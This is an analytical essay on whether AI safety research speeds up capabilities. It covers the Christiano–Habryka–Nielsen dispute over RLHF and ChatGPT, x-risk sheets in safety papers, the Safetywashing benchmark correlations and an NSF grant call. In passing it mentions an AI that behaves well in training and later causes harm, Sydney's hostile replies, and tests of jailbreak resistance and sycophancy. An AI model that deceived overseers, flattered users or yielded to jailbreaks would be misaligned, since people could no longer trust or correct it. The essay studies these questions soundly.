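A large unexplained gap would still be only indirect evidence of motivated reasoning, like all the evidence from impact statements so far. Some authors may know that their paper makes a harm more likely and prefer not to say so in print. An anonymous survey of the same authors could help identify them. Those who report a larger effect in the survey were probably withholding it, while those who give the same low estimate may believe it, whether or not they reached it honestly.

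### Authors who overstate their influence

Worried authors may make the opposite mistake and exaggerate their work's side effects. The thought that one's paper will speed up AI can be frightening, but it is also flattering, because only an important paper could do so. Warning that a method is dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise that it works. If Kunda is right, people who want to see themselves as important or especially responsible would search their memories for reasons to think their work matters, just as other authors search for reasons to think it doesn't.

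This could happen without any such motive. After a year on one method, an author can list a dozen possible uses for it but may know little about the five other methods that would do the same job. The author may then expect a paper to bring some capability forward by six months when the true figure is a week, and may hold back a safety result worth publishing.

The abstract-against-statement check could detect this too, because these authors would describe harms as newer or larger than their abstracts or the experts suggest. But if half the authors understate their side effects and half overstate them by the same amount, the average gap will be zero, so anyone who runs the check should report how many authors err in each direction and by how much.

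## A researcher's defence of his own work on RLHF

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has publicly estimated how much his safety research sped up AI. He defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which he posted on LessWrong two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Critics replied with their own estimates, and much of the argument was about whether someone else would have done the same work.

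RLHF, the method used in the 2020 summarization paper, lets developers teach a model things people recognise easily but can't define, such as what makes an answer helpful. The post *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* names Christiano as first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF.

### Why he did the work

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered testing it with feedback from a computer program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. A prototype with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which wrote the 2020 summarization paper. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

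Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough to make powerful AI safe. People can't reward the right actions if they can't judge the consequences, and an AI system might behave well in training and later cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He hoped to address these problems with more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. But these methods also relied on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI that way. He wanted to show them that it could work.

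Christiano thinks the early work was worthwhile because it let researchers study how RLHF fails in real systems instead of only predicting it. He thinks it also gave them practice turning theoretical proposals into working software, and components they could reuse in debate and similar methods. These benefits are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their size, even though he estimates the size of the downsides.

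### What he concedes

In a footnote he added long after the original post, Christiano "wildly" guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. Both estimates cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF.

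He gave several reasons for thinking the effect was small. In early 2023 he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" and that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then. He also thought safety researchers in general contribute little to capability because there are few of them and they aren't trying to.

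The claim about imitation is hard to reconcile with his team's 2020 paper, in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on feedback to those from a model ten times as large that was trained to imitate human writing. This result doesn't settle the matter, because a company could train a model to imitate the best-rated answers instead, and people's preferences between summaries don't show how much revenue a product will earn.

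Christiano also argues that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would achieve less than it seems. He thinks people would underestimate what models could do, invest less for a while, and then catch up suddenly once they realised their mistake. He expects most useful safety research to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so he would rather progress were slower at that point than now. This may be right, but nobody knows how much of the delay companies would make up. The argument would also excuse a good deal of work aimed only at capability.

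### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was "very confused" by Christiano's view of RLHF's commercial importance. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and Habryka attributed most of that success to RLHF, which he thought was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

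Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's effect to the way OpenAI had packaged the model. ChatGPT could hold a conversation, anyone could try it, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

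Two models that OpenAI sold to developers give some evidence of how much RLHF improves a model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a "real but modest" amount. But other commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, because OpenAI trained it on outputs that human reviewers rated highly. They also thought the two models might have had different pretraining data. The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of what reinforcement learning added, and probably understates what human feedback as a whole contributed.

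A modest average improvement can also matter a great deal to a company worried about its chatbot's worst answers. Habryka argued that RLHF made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier ones. He pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, notorious for its hostile replies. He called Sydney "economically unviable", relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some other models without RLHF did not. Sydney isn't much evidence either way, because it is only one chatbot and it's unclear how Microsoft trained it.

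### From dollars to weeks

Christiano objected that if Habryka gave every important event as much credit as ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in AI investment. Another commenter replied that if two people found a company, and neither would have done so without the other, each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to twice the company. Christiano accepted that a hundred separate causes could each move investment up or down by $10 billion, because some would cancel out. So the existence of other causes doesn't refute Habryka's figure.

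The disagreement narrowed once Habryka explained that he meant total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of that, which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards powerful AI than most AI investment does. He also worried that a race between large, less careful companies would make AI harder to regulate.

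Both estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and only part of that effect is due to RLHF. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more. Christiano gave no percentage, but his view that imitation would have worked almost as well implies a much smaller share.

### The models that RLHF needed

RLHF research may also have encouraged OpenAI to build larger models. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, Amodei recalled that using RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones weren't smart enough for it. If he is right, a safety project was partly responsible for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and any estimate of RLHF's effect on capabilities that counts only improvements to finished models will be too low.

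"The whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. Another co-founder immediately added that the safety team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, so that people would take its concerns seriously. Still, Christiano thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models. He treats this as separate from RLHF, but Amodei's account suggests that the two were hard to separate at the time.

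### Would somebody else have done it?

*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from around the time of GPT-2, says safety researchers then commonly thought they needn't worry much about capability side effects, because somebody else would probably do the same work within about six months. The researcher who wrote it mostly agreed, having passed up several ambitious capability projects and each time seen someone else do something similar soon afterwards.

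That experience is relevant but may not apply to RLHF. Many groups compete to make AI more capable, so a promising capability project is likely to have rivals. By Christiano's account, most researchers in 2017 thought training on human judgements was impractical. This makes his contribution look more valuable, but it also means another group is less likely to have been six months behind. The proposal itself warned that safety researchers might have accepted the replaceability argument through motivated reasoning or groupthink, and suggested that one to four people spend up to two years investigating it properly.

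Christiano argues that RLHF had little commercial value when his team developed it, and that someone else would have developed it by the time it became commercially valuable. He doesn't claim that a rival was close behind in 2017. In the case of ChatGPT, he thought John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT, so he was in a position to do this.

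Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. The only other RLHF team he knew of was at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. DeepMind was also an early user, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

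Habryka has the stronger argument here. OpenAI had been publishing its results for years, and a company that doesn't copy a published method is unlikely to have been about to invent it. He understated his case by putting the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, when it was about two and a half years. But few companies had a language model good enough to make RLHF worthwhile before 2022. The others might have become interested very quickly once they had one, so the history is compatible with a delay of a few months or a few years.

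Another commenter thought Christiano faced a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capability. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that speeding things up is the main effect of most science and engineering. He added that even if his work did advance capability, one still has to weigh the harm against the benefits. This is a good answer, though others may also have produced the benefits without him.

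### Why he would not avoid every side effect

Christiano has separately argued that safety researchers shouldn't avoid all work that improves capability. Making AI systems more reliable, for example, removes an obstacle to selling them, and so does stopping them from confidently stating falsehoods. A researcher who avoided every such project would have to give up many realistic approaches to safety in return for a small delay. Christiano would instead subtract a cost from the benefit:

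net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

Here X is how much safety progress someone would give up to avoid a given amount of acceleration. On this view, a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capability can be better than a project that produces one unit of safety and no capability.

To show that the acceleration is usually small, he imagined a field in which 10 percent of researchers work on safety and ignore side effects completely. He thought they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, while the same number of additional capability researchers might speed it up by 3 percent. The 3 percent figure seems reasonable, since Greenblatt's model of software progress gives about 5 percent for a 10 percent increase in research labour, without counting the slower growth of hardware.

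But an average is little help in judging RLHF, which people are discussing because it was unusually successful. If 99 safety projects add nothing to capability and one adds a great deal, the average will be low, but that one project could still be a mistake. Christiano acknowledges that the details of a particular case can overturn his general estimate.

One critic preferred a simpler rule that safety researchers should try to minimize capability side effects. The critic agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what matters in the end, but didn't trust researchers to weigh it case by case when competition and motivated reasoning push them towards building stronger models. The rule would prevent some self-serving decisions, but it would also have ruled out RLHF whether or not RLHF was worth it.

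### An example with numbers

Suppose a safety team has a method that companies would otherwise need six more months to develop. The method affects 10 percent of AI progress, so publishing it brings powerful AI forward by 0.6 months, or about 18 days. However, there is a probability p that another team is about to publish the same method, in which case the first team's paper doesn't change the pace at all:

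expected acceleration = 18 days × (1 − p)

Suppose also that the paper gives safety research an early start, which the team values as much as a five-day delay in powerful AI. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that another team does the same | Expected acceleration | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 days | +3.2 days |
| 80% | 3.6 days | +1.4 days |
| 70% | 5.4 days | −0.4 days |
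| 50% | 9 days | −4 days |

The team should publish if p is above about 72 percent and hold the method back otherwise. An author who estimates p at 80 percent and a critic who estimates it at 70 therefore reach opposite conclusions, although their estimates differ by only 10 points. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for a single method, and once the team has published, nobody will find out what the other team would have done.

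The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the method affects only 5 percent of progress, the acceleration is at most 9 days and the team should publish whenever p is above 44 percent. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, before any allowance for other teams, the threshold rises to between 82 and 91 percent. If Christiano's estimate of a few days is right, a benefit worth five days would probably justify publishing whatever p is.

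The example has so far assumed that only this team could provide the safety benefit. If safety researchers could use the other team's version instead, a five-day benefit shrinks to one day when p is 80 percent, compared with 3.6 days of harm. When the same probability applies to both the benefit and the harm, replaceability reduces the net effect but cannot make a harmful paper beneficial.

Christiano has a reason to treat them differently. If safety researchers could use RLHF for several years before it became commercially important, they benefited early, while companies gained little that they wouldn't have had anyway. But he says the argument he finds most compelling against his work's impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need.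 Researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else. The early start was therefore worth less than he had hoped, so the figure of five days in the example should be lower.

### Nielsen's reassessment

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, returned to the dispute two years later in *ASI existential risk* (2025) and was more critical. He thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because earlier chatbots were often offensive. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards superhuman AI. He expects this to happen repeatedly, because each new technique for making AI behave acceptably also makes it easier to sell.

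Nielsen doesn't estimate how many days or weeks RLHF saved. He mainly disagrees with Christiano about the benefit. He thinks even a perfectly obedient AI system could be catastrophic if it made terrible weapons cheap and easy to build, and that other people could use the same training techniques to build systems with fewer restrictions. In the numerical example, he would question the five days more than the value of p.

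He calls most technical work on controlling AI "market-supplied safety", meaning companies will pay for it because it improves their products. He advises people to work on what companies won't pay for, such as better ways to govern AI. He also believes that many of the people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

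His advice is more convincing than his accusation. If companies will always find someone to do the work, one researcher's decision to accept or refuse it has little effect on the pace of AI, so accepting does little harm. The accusation fits people who develop a method before companies want it, as Christiano's team did, but their safety contribution would also be the hardest to replace.

### What each side knows and wants

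Christiano knew things about RLHF's history that his critics could learn only from him or his colleagues, such as which prototypes had failed and what other researchers had thought of the idea. Such knowledge helps in judging how soon someone else would have tried RLHF. He had no such advantage with ChatGPT, because he had left OpenAI almost two years before its release. He wrote "I bet" when claiming that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on examples of good answers.

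Christiano was too optimistic even about his own projects. He reports that he expected to finish two early language-model projects about 2.5 times faster than was realistic, and that he misjudged the size of model that debate would need. He deserves credit for volunteering both mistakes, but they suggest that an estimate he calls a wild guess could be wrong by a large factor.

He had a stake in the answer, because he had spent about four years on RLHF and still favoured research that built on it. A finding that it did more harm than good would have counted against both his past work and his plans. Money seems a less likely motive, since Nielsen names him among the people who have made large financial sacrifices for AI safety. The replaceability argument is also partly against his interest, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, he deserves less credit for it.

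The critics weren't neutral either. Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI, so a large effect would prove him right. Nielsen recommends work on governance and on defences against dangerous technology, and he has written about both. The experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that people fool themselves most easily when the facts are ambiguous, and both sides had to guess what other companies would have done.

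The exchange was still more informative than most impact statements, because both men gave numbers and revised some of them. It would have been more useful if Christiano had published his estimates in 2017, including the probability that an unconnected company would train a language model on human feedback within three years. Readers could then have compared his forecast with events, instead of relying on what the participants remembered after ChatGPT had made the subject contentious.

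## Safety papers that answer a direct question about capability gains

Since 2022, safety researchers have been able to report capability side effects on the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that they can add to a paper as an appendix. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Six of the sheet's 15 questions are about capability, so authors who complete it have to address the subject, which NeurIPS and ICML let them avoid. Several groups have published their answers. In 2024, a team that included both inventors of the sheet measured how closely scores on common safety tests correlate with general capability, which helps in checking some of those answers.

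### The capability questions

Two of the six questions need a written answer. Authors first explain how the work improves safety "more than it improves general capabilities". They then name a way in which it "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". For the other four, they tick a box if:

- the work makes progress on tasks that capability researchers usually study;
- it helps research towards any of 19 general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness;
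- general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans;
- it improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of improving them.

The first question is worded as if the work improves safety more than capability, which encourages a favourable answer. In their notes on the form, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a "simple avenue" for answering it is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capability side effects. They call the second question a devil's advocate question and meant it to push authors the other way. But its last few words let authors avoid discussing capability by naming an unrelated danger.

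The boxes are hard to interpret. An empty box can mean either that the answer is no or that the question doesn't apply, and a tick doesn't show how large the effect is. The box for general goals lists so many that a strict author would tick it for most machine-learning papers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give better advice in the main text. They want researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety goal and how much it changes a standard measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The sheet doesn't require either number.

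### Five sample sheets

As examples, Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the sheet for five existing papers, including two of their own. One of their own papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote on the sheet that this change "contributes to general capabilities research".

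They still left the box for general goals empty, although efficiency is on the list. They explained that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. The second reason is a replaceability argument, and probably a good one for a small software change. But someone who looked only at the boxes would not learn that the work had a side effect.

The sample for a paper on adversarial training has the best evidence. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately distorted pictures. It also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and training takes much more computation, so the method reduces capability in the setting the paper studied. But other researchers had found that adversarial training could improve language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this and leave the boxes empty, partly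 because the language-model research "is also not part of this work". Authors who exclude what other people do with a method will leave out most capability side effects.

Their other paper was about anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Elsewhere in the same document, they plot anomaly detection performance against ImageNet accuracy. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much. Authors should offer this kind of evidence, but the sample sheet relies on a verbal argument that anomaly detection mostly doesn't affect general capabilities.

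### What other researchers admitted

The answers in six papers with completed sheets vary widely. The papers aren't a random sample, and researchers who volunteer to fill in such a form probably care about side effects more than most.

In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions for training and testing AI forecasters. They hoped such forecasters would eventually help political leaders avoid conflicts. On the sheet, they called the relation to general capabilities "currently unclear" and ticked the box for general goals. They recommended that safety researchers abandon the topic if capability side effects proved hard to avoid even when researchers only engineered better forecasting systems. Few authors say what would make them stop, but this condition would have been more useful with a test, since readers can't tell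 from the sheet when side effects have become hard to avoid.

The paper's main evidence that forecasting is a separate skill is that IQ predicts people's forecasting ability only to some extent, and hardly at all at the extremes. This is relevant to the question about human aptitude, but it is weak evidence about AI, because what makes one model more capable than another, such as more training data, may not resemble the differences between two people.

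*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) introduced datasets for testing whether AI can predict the emotions that a video will evoke, and called it "highly unlikely" that these would lead to general advances. The paper conceded that the task might be hard enough to inspire better video understanding, but said researchers could probably improve performance in narrower ways, such as by collecting more data on emotions. Researchers could avoid the side effect that way, but the argument doesn't show that they would. The paper also argued that recognising emotions is not strongly correlated with general cognitive ability, because most people are good at it. This doesn't follow, because a skill that most people have can still be correlated with other traits. Most adults can read, for example, but people with more education tend to read better.

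*Representation Engineering* (2023) presents ways to detect and adjust concepts such as honesty inside a language model. In its sheet, the researchers briefly argue that the underlying model "is fixed and has its behavior nudged", so general capabilities don't improve in any broad way. This is reasonable, since the method doesn't produce a larger or better-trained model, but a clever prompt also leaves the model fixed and can make it much more useful. The researchers had instructions for applying their method to standard tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and results on those tests would have been better support than the argument. Asked for a drawback, they wrote that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race to build AI faster. That may be true, but it concerns attitudes to risk, not what the method adds to capability.

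The form asks for a comparison between safety and capability. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, answers a slightly different question. It says its framework shows how efforts to improve capabilities should first consider safety, and concludes that the framework promotes safety more than it hinders safety. The paper contains no new method, so its effect on capabilities is probably negligible, and it could have said so.

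*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for contradictions in a model's answers, which can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. The sheet has the shortest explanation of the six: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." This is the only answer that describes something the researchers did about a side effect. Readers can't check it without seeing the ideas that were removed. It also doesn't address whether the remaining method could itself help train better models.

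### The clearest admission

Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, went furthest in answering the question about capability gains. Their 2022 paper, *The Expertise Problem*, studied RLHF with several teachers with different expertise. Existing methods treat all human feedback as equally reliable, though a chemist and a lawyer will make different mistakes.

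In a safety paper posted in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers wrote that reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's preferences, had already made language models significantly more capable. They said further improvements might hasten existential risk and let more people train advanced AI for antisocial purposes. They noted that safety researchers often describe such gains as reducing the "alignment tax", but thought the gains plausibly sped up AI development anyway. They expected better reward modelling to reduce existential risk on balance, but said they were uncertain.

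The admission is about the whole line of research, and their own paper probably contributed very little. They used four simulated teachers and two simple control tasks. In one, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the average reward rose from 259 to 890 when the program consulted the most expert teacher for each question. But the researchers told the program who the expert was, which it would have to find out with real people. As they pointed out, they mainly described a problem rather than solving it.

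Even so, this is a better answer than the usual claim that a paper adds no harm beyond its subfield. Daniels-Koch and Freedman told readers that the value of their paper depends mostly on the value of reward modelling, and referred them to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. A reader who thinks RLHF did more harm than good can therefore judge the paper accordingly. They may have found it easier to be frank because language models trained with RLHF had already improved so visibly that denying the capability gains would have been hard to defend.

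All six papers support their main answers with arguments, facts about people or results from other papers. None of them supports its main answer by measuring how its own work affected general capability.

### How "Safetywashing" measures the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured whether scores on safety tests correlate with general ability in AI models. The title is a term for passing off capability improvements as progress on safety. The x-risk sheet has authors consider a related question, whether a skill correlates with general ability in humans.

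They first needed a single capability score for each model. They took 26 language models trained to chat or follow instructions, and 12 standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and the same spread. The capability score of a model is then a weighted sum of its 12 rescaled results:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

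Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If most models that do well on one test also do well on the others, this one score contains most of the information in all 12, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

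Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + …) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between one model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 percent, and exactly opposite ones give −100 percent. With five models, if only the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent.

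For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety test with a similar figure is about as closely related to them as they are to each other. The researchers treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

### The results

In the table, a higher score on every test means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

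| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
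| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Most of these scores also correlated with training compute, so a company could improve its results just by training a larger model.

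How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend as much on how researchers calculate it as on what it measures. For calibration, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent using the Brier score but only 20.1 percent using a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as predictions become more decisive. Suppose one model is 50 percent sure of every answer and right half the time, while another is 90 percent sure and right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score (0.09 rather than 0.25, where lower is better) only because it is more accurate.

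Some of the results also test the 2022 advice of Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had thought about the problem for years but could not reliably tell which tests would measure something separate from capability. They had recommended work on calibration as a way to avoid capability side effects, and the low figure for calibration error fits that. They had also suggested teaching AI about lasting human values instead of users' task preferences, because users prefer smarter models. But ETHICS, a test that Hendrycks helped create, followed capability slightly more closely than MT-Bench, which is based on users' preferences.

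Ren and colleagues conclude more generally that verbal arguments are a poor guide to these correlations. That seems likely, but they didn't test it properly. Hendrycks wrote the lists of arguments for and against each research area, and nobody had to predict the correlations. The researchers also thought one result, that more capable models know more about weapons, was obvious without measurement. A fair test would have been to ask safety researchers to guess the correlations before seeing them.

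The individual figures are imprecise too. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33 percent is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to more than 60 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several models came from the same families. So the contrast between ETHICS and sycophancy is secure, but a larger study might not reproduce the low figure for Discrim-Eval.

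### From a safety test to a safety paper

A high correlation between capability and a test score means that more capable models tend to do better on the test. Raising a model's score may still not make it more capable, so the correlation doesn't show that a paper has a large capability side effect. For example, models that are good at mathematics usually recognise moral considerations, but teaching a model to recognise them may not improve its mathematics at all.

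The correlation is better evidence about a paper's safety benefit than about its capability gains. If models score higher on a safety test as they become more capable, a paper that raises the score may only bring forward an improvement that would have happened without it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

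Judging a paper requires checking how its method affects both capability and safety scores. Suppose an ordinary model scores 70 on a capability test and 60 on a truthfulness test, and that across existing models each extra capability point usually comes with 1.5 more truthfulness points.

| | Capability | Truthfulness | Truthfulness expected at that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 70 | 60 | 60 |
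| With method A | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| With method B | 78 | 72 | 72 |

Method B scores higher on truthfulness, but its entire gain is what we would expect from a more capable model. Method A makes the model more truthful without making it more capable. Two papers could present these methods using the same test, with the same correlation, yet the correct answers on their x-risk sheets would be opposite.

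A low correlation between benchmark scores and capability can make a paper's capability side effects look smaller than they are. MACHIAVELLI and Jiminy Cricket both use text adventures to test how agents behave, and MACHIAVELLI scores don't rise with capability. But the Jiminy Cricket paper also produced faster software, a side effect that comparing game scores would not reveal. A paper about resisting jailbreaks could likewise contain a trick that halves everyone's training costs.

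Ren and colleagues left out transparency and anomaly detection because these areas had no well-established tests, so their results can't be used to check the answers in the sheets for Representation Engineering or the anomaly-detection paper. They also recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change, and their 2024 figures may not hold for current models.

Authors could still do much better than a verbal argument by testing a model with and without their method, on a few capability tests as well as the safety test. The comparison wouldn't show what other people might do with the method, as the adversarial training example shows, but it would at least catch a method like B, and a reviewer could ask for it.

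### An exclusion in a grant call

Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The National Science Foundation had already tried to guard against something like this in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy. It offered $20 million over two years for research on safe AI, with grants of up to $1.5 million, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

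The LessWrong post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* presented the grant call as banning research with large capability side effects. One reader objected that the call's wording is narrower. It rules out making a system safer merely by making it less incompetent, but doesn't clearly rule out research that gives a model a better understanding of its own situation, or tools for studying a model's workings that turn out more useful for capability than for safety.

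The objection is right, because the rule concerns how a project makes AI safer, not its other effects. A proposal to improve accuracy in the hope of reducing accidents would fail. A new safety check that also halved the cost of training would pass, since its safety benefit wouldn't come from the cheaper training. The word "primarily" also allows some of a project's safety benefit to come from better general performance. Elsewhere in the call, the National Science Foundation invited methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic", which could easily increase capability.

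The call also excluded research on defending AI systems against adversaries, perhaps because other programs already funded it. In the later measurements, more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which suggests that some of this work is unusually easy to separate from capability.

The National Science Foundation required proposals to have four sections, on the components of the system, the rationale, the safety plan and how the applicants would validate it, and returned any proposal that was missing one. Applicants didn't have to estimate what their work might add to capability. The foundation later announced a project at Harvard on mathematical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended. That is clearly safety research, but such assurances would also make a model easier for a company to sell. A fifth required section, with a plan to test general performance with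 and without the new method, would have added perhaps a page to each proposal and given the foundation something to check when the results came in.
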